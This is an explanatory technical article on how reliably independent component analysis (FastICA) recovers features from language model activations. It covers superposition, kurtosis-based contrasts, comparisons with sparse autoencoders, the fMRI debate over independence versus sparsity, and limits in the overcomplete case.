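# How reliable is independent component analysis for finding features in neural network activations from limited samples?

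## What is independent component analysis, and why apply it to neural network activations?

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method for splitting mixed measurements into the separate signals behind them, when neither the signals nor the way they were mixed is known. The textbook *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja, 2001) dates the method's invention to the early 1980s and its rise to the mid-1990s, when much better algorithms appeared. Engineers use ICA to separate overlapping voices, and neuroscientists use it to remove the effects of eye blinks and heartbeats from brain recordings. More recently, some researchers have applied it to the internal activations of language models, hoping that the signals it separates are the properties of the text that the model represents.

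### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector of d numbers and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the token's vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds it to the token's vector. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one token after one layer is an activation. GPT-2 Small, an old model still common in experiments, has 12 layers and d = 768, so a text of 1,000 tokens yields 1,000 activations of 768 numbers each at every layer.

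Reading those 768 numbers one at a time is rarely informative. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observe in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a single neuron in a large language model seldom corresponds to one clean property of the input. In some parts of a model, there is no reason to expect it to. For example, one could apply an invertible linear transformation to all of a model's word vectors and undo it in the next set of weights. The model would behave exactly as before, even though the coordinates of its word vectors had changed entirely.

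The usual proposal is to look at directions instead. It assumes that each feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents (such as the text being in French or the current word following "the"), has its own direction in the d-dimensional space. An activation is then the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature at that token. The best-known hint that this is roughly true comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen". This is still a hypothesis, and anything useful ICA might find here depends on it.

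A d-dimensional space can contain at most d mutually perpendicular directions. In superposition, a network represents k > d features in that space, along directions that are not all perpendicular. The idea predates 2022, when Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in small networks. One of these networks compresses five features of differing importance into a two-dimensional hidden layer and is trained to reconstruct all five. The hidden layer is h = Wf and the output is ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where f holds the feature values and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features are always active, the network represents the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. As the features become active less often, it represents more of them, at oblique angles, until all five are included.

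Overlapping features interfere with each other, because reading along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every overlapping feature active at the same token. If each feature is active only with a small probability p, this interference is uncommon, and the ReLU can filter out much of what remains. Without the ReLU, the network stores only as many features as it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results carry over to real networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory that followed, starts from their definition of superposition and adds the condition that some decoder can recover the overlapping features to within a stated error.

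### From microphones to activations

The textbook illustration of ICA has nothing to do with language models. Two people talk at once in a room with two microphones. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, write what the microphones record at each moment as

x₁ = a₁₁s₁ + a₁₂s₂
x₂ = a₂₁s₁ + a₂₂s₂

where s₁ and s₂ are the two voices and the four coefficients depend on how far each speaker stands from each microphone. With any number of speakers and microphones this becomes x = As. The vector x is the only thing anyone observes. Both the mixing matrix A and the sources s are unknown, which is why the problem goes by the name of blind source separation. If A were known, recovering the voices would be a matter of inverting a matrix.

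*Independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen, 2013) lists three assumptions that make the problem solvable: the sources are statistically independent of one another, their distributions are not Gaussian, and A is square and invertible, so there are as many sources as measurements.

In a language model, each of the d coordinates of the activation corresponds to a microphone, each token to a moment in time, and each feature to a speaker. The columns of A are the feature directions, and the entries of s are the feature strengths at that token. The hypothesis that features are directions therefore has the same equation as the ICA model. However, superposition violates ICA's third assumption, because it means that A has more columns than rows.

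Even when all three assumptions hold, ICA cannot recover the scale, sign or order of the sources. Doubling a source and halving its column of A leaves x unchanged, so by convention every source gets a variance of one. Flipping the sign of both, or reordering the sources along with their columns, also leaves x unchanged. Hyvärinen calls these indeterminacies rather trivial, and they are for voices, but the sign needs some care with language models. In *ICA Lens*, a study of ICA on three small language models, Liu and Han (2026) found a component in GPT-2 Small that responds to the word "after" with a score of about −22. The minus sign has no meaning by itself, but the positive and negative sides of a component can respond to unrelated things, so Liu and Han label them separately. The numbering of components is also arbitrary, so comparing two fits requires matching their components by direction.

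### How FastICA finds the directions

*Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (Ricci, Bardone and Goldt, 2025) describes FastICA as the most popular ICA algorithm in practice. FastICA starts from a table of n activations, with one row per token and d numbers per row.

It begins by subtracting the mean activation from every row. Then comes whitening, a linear change of coordinates after which the data have unit variance in every direction and no correlations. If the covariance matrix of the activations factors as EDEᵀ, with the eigenvectors in E and the eigenvalues in the diagonal matrix D, then

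z = D^(−1/2) Eᵀ (x − mean)

is white. One can drop the directions with the smallest eigenvalues at this point and keep only m of the d dimensions. Hyvärinen and Oja recommend doing so in many cases, since it reduces noise and guards against overfitting.

Whitening removes about half of the unknown parameters, because in the new coordinates the mixing matrix must be orthogonal (a rotation, possibly with a reflection). For d = 768, the number of unknowns falls from 589,824 to 294,528. Hyvärinen and Oja illustrate this in two dimensions. Two independent sources, each uniform over an interval, fill a square when plotted against each other. Mixing shears the square into a parallelogram, and whitening turns it back into a square rotated by an unknown angle, so only that angle remains to be found.

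Variances and correlations are of no help in finding it, because white data remain white however one rotates them. FastICA relies instead on the central limit theorem, by which a sum of independent variables tends to look more Gaussian than the variables themselves. A direction that blends several sources should therefore give a more bell-shaped distribution than a direction that isolates one, and the algorithm looks for the rotation that makes the projections as un-Gaussian as possible. (If the sources are Gaussian to begin with, every angle looks the same and the search fails.)

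This requires a measure of non-Gaussianity, called a contrast. The classical choice is excess kurtosis, which is E[y⁴] − 3 for a variable y with mean zero and variance one. It is zero for a Gaussian and large for a variable that is usually near zero but occasionally far from it, as one would expect of a rare feature. Suppose two independent sources each have excess kurtosis 10, and we project the data onto a direction at an angle θ from the first. The projection has excess kurtosis 10(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ), which reaches its maximum of 10 when the direction lines up with either source and its minimum of 5 halfway between them.

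Hyvärinen and Oja point out that a few extreme observations can determine the value of kurtosis, which is a significant weakness when data are scarce. The common alternative is to average log cosh(y) over the tokens and measure how far the result is from the value for a Gaussian. This is less sensitive to extreme observations because log cosh(y) grows roughly like the absolute value of y, while kurtosis uses the fourth power.

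To find one direction, FastICA picks a random unit vector w and repeatedly replaces it with

w⁺ = E[z g(wᵀz)] − E[g′(wᵀz)] w

rescaled to length one. Here g is the derivative of the contrast function (tanh, in the case of log cosh), g′ is the derivative of g, and E stands for the average over the n tokens. The formula is an approximate Newton step, and the iteration stops when the old and the new w point along the same line. Its first term is a weighted average of the whitened activations, with weights that depend on how each token currently projects onto w. With kurtosis the weight is the cube of the projection, so a token with ten times the projection of another pulls a thousand times as hard. With tanh the weight never exceeds one.

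To find m directions, the algorithm updates m such vectors in parallel and makes them perpendicular again after every step, which stops them from all converging to the same peak. The vectors form the rows of a matrix W. Multiplying a token's whitened activation by W gives m signed numbers, called scores, one for each row. Each row defines a component.

Five quantities decide how much one can expect from this procedure.

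| Symbol | Meaning | Liu and Han, one layer of GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| n | tokens used in the fit | 1,000,000 |
| d | dimensions of the activation | 768 |
| m | dimensions searched after whitening | at most 768 |
| k | features the network represents | unknown |
| p | probability that a given feature is active at a token | unknown |

Papers use these letters in conflicting ways. Hyvärinen and Oja write n for the number of microphones, while Shi and colleagues write d for the number of features and m for the width of the layer, so readers need to convert formulas to the same notation before comparing them.

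### What principal component analysis leaves out

ICA includes the more familiar principal component analysis (PCA) as a first step, since the eigenvectors used for whitening are the principal components. PCA ranks directions only by variance. Ricci and colleagues write that ICA reduces to PCA if the contrast is y². On whitened data, that contrast equals one in every direction, so it cannot distinguish between them.

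Lack of correlation is also a much weaker condition than independence. In Hyvärinen's example, the data take only the values (−1, 0), (1, 0), (0, −1) and (0, 1), equally often. The two coordinates have zero correlation, but they are dependent because the second must be 0 whenever the first is −1. PCA cannot detect this dependence.

Ricci and colleagues ran PCA and ICA on small patches of photographs. PCA returned wave patterns spread across the whole patch, whereas ICA returned small, localised edge detectors, much like the filters that an image-recognition network learns in its first layer. That resemblance is some reason to think that non-Gaussian directions matter in networks too, but it comes from photographs, so it is weak evidence about text.

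### The cost of sparse autoencoders

The standard tool for finding features in language models is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to reconstruct each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. Its encoder turns the activation x into a long list of non-negative numbers, nearly all zero. Its decoder multiplies each number by a corresponding direction and adds up the results. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the number or size of the nonzero numbers. The dictionary is overcomplete, meaning it has more directions than the activation has dimensions, often many times more, so an SAE can in principle represent features in superposition.

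Training a single SAE on a small model takes a modest amount of compute. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports training times of about 3 hours on one H100 processor for 300 million tokens and about 12 hours for 1.5 billion. Larger dictionaries take more compute. The SAEs in *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) had 64 times as many directions as dimensions. Training them on one layer each of two models with fewer than two billion parameters took 116 and 352 hours of A100 time.

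Each SAE covers one layer of one model at one sparsity setting, so covering a whole model means training many of them. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for the Gemma 2 models, is the extreme case. According to Liu and Han, it required hundreds of SAEs, 4 to 16 billion training tokens for each, roughly 20 pebibytes of stored activations, and over a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3. Few people outside a large laboratory could repeat that for every new model.

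Liu and Han fitted ICA to one million activations per layer, a three-hundredth of the smallest number used to train any of those SAEs. FastICA also has no learning rate or sparsity penalty to tune. The comparison somewhat favors ICA, because it returns at most d components, while an SAE returns a dictionary of many thousands. Liu and Han recommend ICA as a first look that can show where an SAE would be worth training. They expect this first look to find something because the directions in public SAE dictionaries are markedly less Gaussian than random directions, although the SAEs weren't trained to make them so. If sparse reconstruction leads to non-Gaussian directions, a method that searches for such directions directly might find some of the same ones with a fraction of the data.

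### Fitting on a corpus and fitting on a window

There are two quite different ways to use ICA on a short text, and descriptions of the method easily blur them.

Liu and Han cut each document in a large collection to at most 1,024 tokens, drew a million token positions at random, and computed the mean, the whitening matrix and the rotation from the activations at those positions. They then kept these fixed. To analyse a new sentence, they run the model on it and multiply each activation by the stored matrices. In a sentence about a woman who stops at a bank to deposit a check, one component of layer 6 rose at "bank" and stayed active near "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". The same component stayed close to zero in a sentence about studying at a library. Liu and Han didn't use either sentence to fit the component's direction, so its behaviour on them is a small test of it.

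Fitting on a window means running the whole procedure on the short text alone. The mean, covariance, whitening and rotation all come from its n tokens, perhaps a few hundred, while d is still 768 or more. This requires no corpus or stored matrices, and the directions adapt to whatever is peculiar to that text. But every average in the FastICA update is now over a few hundred tokens, where Liu and Han had a million, and the tokens on which a component scores highly were also used to fit its direction.

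## What does the method assume about non-Gaussianity and independence, and do activations comply?

The reason to expect ICA to recover real sources, whether it is fitted on a corpus or on a window, is a theorem that requires slightly less than Hyvärinen's three assumptions. The sources must be independent, at most one can be Gaussian, and there can be no more sources than dimensions. The distribution of the data then determines the mixing matrix, apart from the order and scale of its columns. According to *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation*, Comon (1994) showed this in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* using the older Darmois–Skitovitch theorem.

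### Why the theorem holds

If two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that appears in both sums must be Gaussian (the Darmois–Skitovitch theorem).

Now suppose some unmixing of the data gives m independent outputs y = Cs, each with variance one, where C combines the mixing and the unmixing. Because s and y are both white, C must be orthogonal. If a source contributes to more than one output, its column of C has more than one nonzero entry, and by the theorem that source is Gaussian. An orthogonal matrix cannot have exactly one such column, so if any source is spread over several outputs, at least two sources are Gaussian. If at most one source is Gaussian, each output must therefore be a single source up to its sign.

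The same argument applies when many sources are Gaussian. ICA still recovers each non-Gaussian source separately, and only the Gaussian ones stay mixed with one another. Nearly Gaussian noise in many directions of a layer is therefore not a problem in itself.

The theorem assumes that the distribution is known exactly, as it would be with unlimited data. Comon defines ICA as the search for a linear transformation that minimises the statistical dependence between the outputs. One can run this search on any data, so ICA returns components even when the theorem's conditions fail, including when no independent sources exist.

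### What whitening leaves undetermined

Two sources are enough to see why the theorem needs non-Gaussianity. Whitening leaves the data as a rotation of the sources by an unknown angle θ:

z₁ = s₁ cos θ − s₂ sin θ
z₂ = s₁ sin θ + s₂ cos θ

Variances and correlations are the same at every θ, but fourth moments are not. If the sources have excess kurtosis κ₁ and κ₂, the average of z₁²z₂² is

1 + (κ₁ + κ₂) cos²θ sin²θ.

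If two independent sources have unit variance and excess kurtosis κ₁ = κ₂ = 10, the mean product of the two squared coordinates is 1 when the coordinates line up with the sources and 6 when they are rotated 45 degrees away. The coordinates are uncorrelated in both cases, but at 45 degrees they tend to be large in magnitude on the same tokens.

For two Gaussian sources, κ₁ and κ₂ are zero and the average is 1 at every angle. No other statistic would help either. Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja's textbook gives the joint density of two such sources as proportional to exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2). This depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the data does not change it.

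### The kurtosis of a mixture

With more than two sources, a single formula explains why looking for high kurtosis leads to the sources. Take independent sources with mean zero and variance one, and project the data onto a direction of length one. In whitened coordinates the result is y = Σ wᵢsᵢ, with Σ wᵢ² = 1. When one expands y⁴ and averages, every term containing an odd power of some source vanishes, except where the power is four on a single source or two on each of a pair. This leaves

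E[y⁴] = Σ wᵢ⁴ E[sᵢ⁴] + 3 Σ wᵢ²wⱼ²,

where the last sum runs over all ordered pairs with i ≠ j. That sum equals 1 − Σ wᵢ⁴, because the squared weights add up to one. Subtracting 3 from both sides gives

κ(y) = Σ wᵢ⁴ κᵢ.

Suppose a projection contains only one source, with positive kurtosis κ₁, and we move a small share δ of the squared weight onto another source with kurtosis κ₂. The projection's kurtosis becomes (1 − δ)²κ₁ + δ²κ₂, which is about κ₁ − 2δκ₁. It falls even if κ₂ is much larger than κ₁. Every source with positive kurtosis is therefore a local maximum of kurtosis, so FastICA can find sources with lower kurtosis as well as the one with the highest. By the same calculation, a source with negative kurtosis is a local minimum, and a source with zero kurtosis is neither.

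Because kurtosis depends on fourth powers, mixing also dilutes it very quickly. If 768 sources each have an excess kurtosis of 95, a direction that weights them equally has an excess kurtosis of 95/768, or about 0.12. For a random direction, the expected value is 3 × 95/770, or about 0.37. Almost every direction in such a space therefore looks nearly Gaussian, even though every source is strongly non-Gaussian. Ricci and colleagues analysed FastICA with a single non-Gaussian direction and found that the first informative term of the objective is proportional to the fourth power of the overlap between w and that direction. A random starting vector has an overlap of about 1/√d, so for d = 768 the fourth power is less than two millionths.

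### Rare features and common features

What kurtosis should we expect of a feature? The simplest model is a feature that is either on, with probability p, or off. Its variance is p(1 − p) and its fourth central moment is p(1 − p)(1 − 3p(1 − p)), so its excess kurtosis is

κ = (1 − 6p(1 − p)) / (p(1 − p)).

The table gives this quantity and two other measures of non-Gaussianity for several values of p. Skewness is the third moment of the standardised variable, which here is (1 − 2p)/√(p(1 − p)). The last column is the average of log cosh(y) minus the Gaussian value of about 0.375.

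| Probability of being on (p) | Excess kurtosis | Skewness | Log cosh, relative to Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 995 | 31.6 | −0.34 |
| 0.01 | 95 | 9.8 | −0.28 |
| 0.05 | 15 | 4.1 | −0.17 |
| 0.1 | 5.1 | 2.7 | −0.09 |
| 0.21 | 0 | 1.4 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | −2 | 0 | +0.06 |

A search based on kurtosis strongly favours rare features. Kurtosis is zero for a feature that is on at about 21% of tokens, so the search cannot find such a feature, however important it is to the model. For a feature that is on at 50% of tokens, kurtosis is −2, the lowest value possible for any variable. FastICA can in principle find this feature as a minimum, but the signal is weak compared with that of a rare feature, whose kurtosis can be in the hundreds. The formula is also symmetric, so a feature that is on at 99% of tokens has the same kurtosis as one that is on at 1%.

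FastICA can use skewness as its contrast. It would then detect the feature at p = 0.21, where skewness is still 1.4, but not one at p = 0.5. Skewness is a poor default because it is zero for any source with a symmetric distribution.

Log cosh, the more common choice, also has a blind spot, near p = 0.23, which is close to that of kurtosis. But it favors extremely rare features less. Going from p = 0.01 to p = 0.001 multiplies kurtosis by ten but changes the log-cosh measure only from −0.28 to −0.34. This difference matters because a small sample can produce high kurtosis even when no feature is present.

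The blind spot also depends on the feature having a constant strength whenever it is on. If its strength follows an exponential distribution, the excess kurtosis is about 26 at p = 0.21 and 10 at p = 0.5. Graded features are therefore easier for ICA to find than the on/off model suggests. The features it is most likely to miss are on often and have two well-separated levels, and one marking whether the model is inside a quotation may be an example.

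### Measurements in three language models

Liu and Han measured excess kurtosis at each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They rescaled one million activations to unit length and projected them onto 32,768 random directions, the decoder directions of public SAEs, and the directions found by ICA. The projections onto random directions were close to Gaussian, and those onto ICA directions were the least Gaussian in all three models.

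ICA's first place in kurtosis is weak evidence about features. Liu and Han fitted FastICA and measured kurtosis on tokens from the same text collection, so the result mainly confirms that the optimisation worked. The SAE result is more informative because an SAE has a different objective. The two objectives are still related, though, because an SAE learns directions that are active at few tokens, and such directions have high kurtosis by the formula above.

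The random directions would probably look near-Gaussian whatever the model represented. Diaconis and Freedman proved that most one-dimensional projections of a large, high-dimensional data set are close to Gaussian, provided the data vectors have similar lengths and are nearly orthogonal to one another. Meckes (2008), in *Quantitative Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, proved versions of this for a fixed number of vectors and dimensions. Liu and Han's rescaling makes all the lengths equal, but near-orthogonality is more doubtful because language model activations tend to concentrate in a few directions.

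Meckes' bounds imply that, if their conditions hold, the expected number of random directions one must try before finding one that looks non-Gaussian grows exponentially with the dimension d. In high dimensions, one therefore needs an optimiser such as FastICA. Meckes also warns against dismissing every near-Gaussian projection as uninteresting, because a projection can look Gaussian for reasons other than this averaging effect. The on/off feature at p = 0.21 is a milder version of the same problem, since its kurtosis matches a Gaussian's even though its distribution is far from Gaussian.

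### A preference for local patterns

If rare features have the highest kurtosis, ICA's most non-Gaussian components should respond to particular words more often than to topics or genres. Liu and Han tested something close to this by measuring how many tokens of context a component needs, which they call its effective receptive field (ERF).

To compute the ERF, they take the token with the component's largest absolute score, then collect all tokens where the score has the same sign and is more than half as large. This usually gives about 20 examples. For each example, they rerun the model on only the k tokens ending at that one, starting with k = 1. They record the smallest k for which the component is among the 15 strongest at that token and has its original sign. If this hasn't happened by k = 11, they record 11. The ERF is the average recorded k over the examples.

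Components with higher kurtosis tend to have smaller ERFs. The rank correlation is between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. Four components of GPT-2 Small that Liu and Han examined closely follow the same pattern:

| What the component responds to | Excess kurtosis | ERF (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| The word "after" | 298 | 1.0 |
| Scientific citations | 33 | 2.0 |
| Gaming language | 31 | 3.2 |
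| Repetition of an earlier section header | 23 | 7.7 |

If these were clean on/off features, a kurtosis of 298 would mean the component is on at about 0.3% of tokens, and a kurtosis of 23 would mean it is on at about 3.6%. Rarity might therefore account for much of the correlation, because a feature tied to one word is rare almost by definition, while a feature of a genre can stay on for a whole document. Liu and Han describe the relationship only as a correlation.

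ICA finds both local patterns and patterns that depend on broad context. Components that depend on one or a few tokens dominate the early layers, but every layer has a mixture, and the components with the largest ERFs are often most common in the middle layers. When ICA searches all d dimensions, it must return d components, including those with low kurtosis. The components that stand out most sharply and are easiest to interpret tend to be local. Liu and Han cite earlier work on SAEs in which features with higher kurtosis received better scores from automated interpretation. They suggest that locality is part of the reason, since a few top examples are enough to reveal a pattern tied to one word. A researcher who keeps only the components with the highest kurtosis, or the clearest labels, will therefore tend to discard those that depend on broad context.

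### Features that are not independent

Non-Gaussianity is easier to satisfy than independence, which is almost certainly false for language. Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009), in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, state that two on/off components are independent only if the share of samples where both are on equals the product of their separate shares. Suppose that 2% of tokens are in French text and 0.2% are French articles such as "le". If these two features were independent, both would be on at 0.004% of tokens. But French articles occur in French text, so both are on at 0.2% of tokens, fifty times as often.

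The French feature and the article feature have a correlation of about 0.31, but ICA always returns components that are uncorrelated over the tokens used in the fit, so no pair of them can match both features exactly. If one component matches the French feature, the other can't match the article feature and will have the wrong score on French text that contains no article.

The damage from correlated features may still be small. If two features have correlation ρ, the best pair of uncorrelated components can each have a correlation of (√(1 + ρ) + √(1 − ρ))/2 with its own feature. This is 0.99 for ρ = 0.31 and 0.89 even for ρ = 0.8. These are upper limits, because FastICA maximizes non-Gaussianity and may not find the best pair.

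Features can also depend on each other without being correlated, for instance if they tend to be strong at the same tokens but with unrelated signs. If flipping the sign of either source leaves their joint distribution unchanged, this dependence adds a term 6w₁²w₂²c to the kurtosis of a mixture of two sources, where c is the average of s₁²s₂² minus 1. Moving a small share δ of the squared weight from source 1 to source 2 then changes the kurtosis by about −2δκ₁ + 6δc, so the pure source remains a local maximum as long as c is less than κ₁/3. That limit is about 32 for a source with an excess kurtosis of 95, but only 0.1 for a source with an excess kurtosis of 0.3. Because rare features have high excess kurtosis, there is some reason to hope that ICA works for them even though its independence assumption is false.

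Some features may not correspond to a single direction. For example, a model might represent the time of day as a point on a circle, using two dimensions, with this representation active at 1% of tokens. If all times are equally likely, every direction in that plane has an excess kurtosis of 147. The plane is clearly distinct from the rest of the space, but the data don't determine a pair of axes within it. ICA would return two strongly non-Gaussian components whose directions within the plane are arbitrary, and a researcher might label each one. Hyvärinen and Oja's textbook includes two extensions for this situation, multidimensional ICA and independent subspace analysis, which group components and allow dependence within a group.

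### Neighbouring tokens and outliers

Dependence between tokens is different from dependence between features. The basic ICA model ignores the order of samples, so shuffling the tokens makes no difference to FastICA. A feature that stays on for a paragraph does not violate the independence of the sources, but it does mean that a thousand consecutive tokens contain less information than a thousand unrelated ones. Liu and Han's million tokens came from about 10,000 documents, roughly 100 from each, which weakens the dependence but does not remove it. When one fits ICA on a window, all the tokens come from the same text. Hyvärinen and Oja's textbook also covers methods that use the order of the samples and do not need non-Gaussian sources, but FastICA is not one of them.

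Language models also produce a few activations that are much longer than the rest, which can make the data strongly non-Gaussian even when no feature of the text is responsible. If activations were Gaussian in every direction, except that a random 1% of them were ten times as long, every direction would have the same excess kurtosis of about 73, so none would stand out. The coordinates would also be dependent, since they would all be large at the same tokens. In practice, the long activations are more likely to share a direction, which gives FastICA a strongly non-Gaussian but possibly meaningless direction to find. For this reason, Liu and Han rescale every activation to length one before fitting, which also makes their near-Gaussian random directions a fairer baseline than raw activations would have provided.

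### The dispute over independence and sparsity

Neuroscientists had a similar argument over brain imaging, where they use ICA to split a functional MRI recording into patterns of activity across many small volumes of the brain. There is no known physical reason for these patterns to be independent, yet the method gives useful results. Daubechies and colleagues argued that two popular ICA algorithms, FastICA and Infomax, succeed because the patterns are sparse, meaning that each is active in only a small part of the brain.

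Daubechies and colleagues drew their main evidence from simulations with two components on a 100-by-100 grid. Each component was active inside a rectangle and had background noise elsewhere. They moved one rectangle to vary the overlap, which determined whether the components were exactly independent. When the rectangles covered 15% and 20% of the grid, both algorithms failed in a case where the components were independent. Moving the rectangles apart made the components dependent, and both algorithms then succeeded. When the rectangles covered only 4% and 5%, both algorithms worked at every degree of overlap. In an experiment with three people watching flashing patterns, sparsity again affected success more than independence did.

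Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013), in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, replied that the failures had a simpler cause. They found that the kurtosis of the simulated components was close to zero in exactly the cases where FastICA had failed. They then ran new simulations in which the sources were always independent and only their distributions changed. One of the algorithms they added, ICA-EBM, adapts to a wider range of distributions. The errors below run from 0 to 1, and Calhoun and colleagues count anything under 0.1 as good.

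| Active region | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | FastICA error | ICA-EBM error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88 and 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 0.26 and 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Large | 0.00 and 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Very large | 5.64 and 5.64 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The kurtosis values are much lower than for on/off features because these sources also fluctuate a lot within each state. FastICA did best with the very large region, where the sources are active almost everywhere and so are the least sparse by Daubechies and colleagues' definition. This is strong evidence that sparsity in that sense is not the explanation. However, Calhoun and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity depends on what one counts as zero. A source that is nearly always active is sparse relative to its usual value, because it rarely departs from it. Kurtosis is high whether a source is rarely active or rarely inactive,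 as with the on/off feature at 99%.

Calhoun and colleagues seem clearly right about the failures. FastICA did poorly because the sources had almost no kurtosis, and a more flexible algorithm separated them. But their new simulations used only independent sources, so they do not test the other half of the original finding, that FastICA can separate sparse sources that are dependent. Calhoun and colleagues do not dispute that half, and say it was already well known.

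That second half is more relevant to language models, because their features are certainly dependent and many are probably rare. It suggests that dependence need not stop FastICA from finding them, so a successful fit is not evidence that the features are independent. Common features with two distinct levels are the most likely to be missed, and for those the choice of algorithm could matter a good deal. Both sets of simulations involved only two sources at a time, though, so they are at best a rough guide to a layer with 768 dimensions.

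## Can it recover more features than the activation has dimensions?

Standard ICA cannot, because it returns at most d components. If a layer with 768 dimensions represents 7,680 features, at least nine in ten get no component of their own. But the model x = As allows any number of sources, and other algorithms can sometimes find all k directions.

Finding the directions (the columns of A) is a different goal from finding the feature values (the entries of s). When k ≤ d and the columns are linearly independent, we can compute s from A and the activation. When k > d, many different sets of values give the same activation. Wang and Seigal (2024) point out in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* that A may still be recoverable in this case, but s is not. Recovering s requires a further assumption, usually that few features are active at the same token.

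### How much of a feature fits into one component

Suppose the k features are uncorrelated and have variance one. Whitening turns the activations into z = Bs, where the d rows of B have length one and are perpendicular to each other. A component with direction w then has the score

y = Σ cᵢsᵢ, with cᵢ = wᵀbᵢ and Σ cᵢ² = 1,

where bᵢ is column i of B. The share of the score's variance that comes from feature i is cᵢ², which is at most the squared length of bᵢ. The squared lengths of the k columns add up to d, because those of the d rows do. So the average feature can supply at most d/k of the variance of any component.

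When there are as many features as dimensions, linear readouts can recover all of the features' variance. With ten times as many features, they can recover at most a tenth of it on average. More data or a better contrast function would not raise this limit, because it applies to every linear readout. Linear readouts can recover a feature much better than average if few others overlap with it, but they then recover the rest less well.

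### Three features in a plane

Take d = 2 and k = 3. The features are independent, each is on with probability p = 0.01 at a constant strength, and their directions are 120 degrees apart. The variance is the same in every direction, so whitening only rescales the data. By the formula for the kurtosis of a mixture, a direction at angle θ from the first feature has excess kurtosis

κ(θ) = (4/9) × 95 × [cos⁴θ + cos⁴(θ − 120°) + cos⁴(θ + 120°)].

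The bracket equals 9/8 for every θ, because cos⁴θ = 3/8 + (1/2)cos 2θ + (1/8)cos 4θ and the cosine terms cancel when summed over three equally spaced angles. Every direction therefore has an excess kurtosis of 47.5. The data are strongly non-Gaussian, but kurtosis can't be used to choose between directions.

Third moments do better because they distinguish the feature directions. Since cos³θ = (3/4)cos θ + (1/4)cos 3θ, the sum of the three cubes is (3/4)cos 3θ, which is largest exactly at the three features. This works only because the features are one-sided, meaning they never fall below their off state. If positive and negative values were equally likely, skewness would be zero in every direction, and the sixth moment would be the lowest that varies with θ.

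The log-cosh contrast also varies, but its best single direction is not a feature.

| Measure | Along a feature | Perpendicular to a feature |
|---|---|---|
| Excess kurtosis | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Skewness | 4.0 | 0 |
| Log cosh, relative to Gaussian | −0.23 | −0.25 |

A direction perpendicular to one feature looks less Gaussian by this measure because the score is zero whenever that feature is on. FastICA must return two perpendicular directions, and the pair with the best total log cosh consists of one feature's direction and the direction perpendicular to it. All three features give equally good pairs, so the starting vectors determine which feature gets a component.

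Even that component's score moves when either of the other two features is on, by half as much and in the opposite direction. The second component is positive for one of those two features and negative for the other. Liu and Han observed that the two sides of a component can respond to unrelated things, which would be expected if this happens in language models but could have other causes.

### Ten times as many features as dimensions

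Now let d = 768 and k = 7,680, with feature directions drawn at random. The features are again independent on/off variables with p = 0.01, and they all have the same variance, which we can set to one. Two random directions in this space have a squared overlap of about 1/768. If we project the activations onto one feature's direction, we get that feature with variance 1, plus interference from 7,679 others with a total variance of about 10. The interference is nearly Gaussian, so the excess kurtosis of the projection is about

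95/11² = 95/121, or 0.8.

For a random direction, it is about 3 × 95/7,680, or 0.04. A true feature direction therefore still stands out by a factor of about twenty, but superposition has reduced its kurtosis from 95 to less than 1. (In whitened coordinates the best readout of the feature does slightly better, with a kurtosis just under 1.)

With unlimited data this would be enough to find single features, because kurtosis has a local maximum very close to each feature's direction in whitened coordinates. Finding 768 features at once is harder, because FastICA's components must be perpendicular to each other. Any two random directions in 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, but the small overlaps add up over 768 directions. For 768 features chosen at random, the closest perpendicular set has an average cosine of only about 0.85 with the true directions (an angle of about 32 degrees).

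When a component matches its feature as well as possible, a tenth of its variance comes from that feature, and its score rises by about 3.2 standard deviations when the feature turns on. The other features, of which about 77 are on at a typical token, add noise with a standard deviation of 0.95. If this noise is Gaussian, the feature is on at roughly nine in ten of the tokens that score above 3.1, but about half the tokens where the feature is on score lower than that. The feature can therefore be on at most of the top-scoring tokens even though nine-tenths of the component's variance comes from other features.

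The assumption of equal variance matters a lot. A feature with ten times the variance of the others would supply half the variance along its own direction, giving an excess kurtosis of about 24. Now suppose every feature has the same strength when it is on, and most have p = 0.01. A feature with p = 0.001 has an excess kurtosis of 995 by itself, but it has only a tenth of the variance of the others, so the projection onto its direction has an excess kurtosis of about 0.1. Maximizing kurtosis normally favors rare features, but in heavy superposition it can favor more common ones instead.

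Liu and Han's four examples from GPT-2 Small had excess kurtosis between 23 and 298, far above 1. If those components correspond to features, the features must be much stronger than average or overlap with far fewer others than in this model. The components that ICA finds most easily are therefore probably a poor guide to how well it would recover a typical feature in superposition.

### Which directions the data determine

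With unlimited data, the directions are often unique even when k is much larger than d. If no source is Gaussian, the distribution of x determines A (up to the order and scale of its columns) as long as no two columns lie on the same line. Wang and Seigal attribute this result to Eriksson and Koivunen (2004). It holds for any k, and the three features at 120 degrees satisfy its condition.

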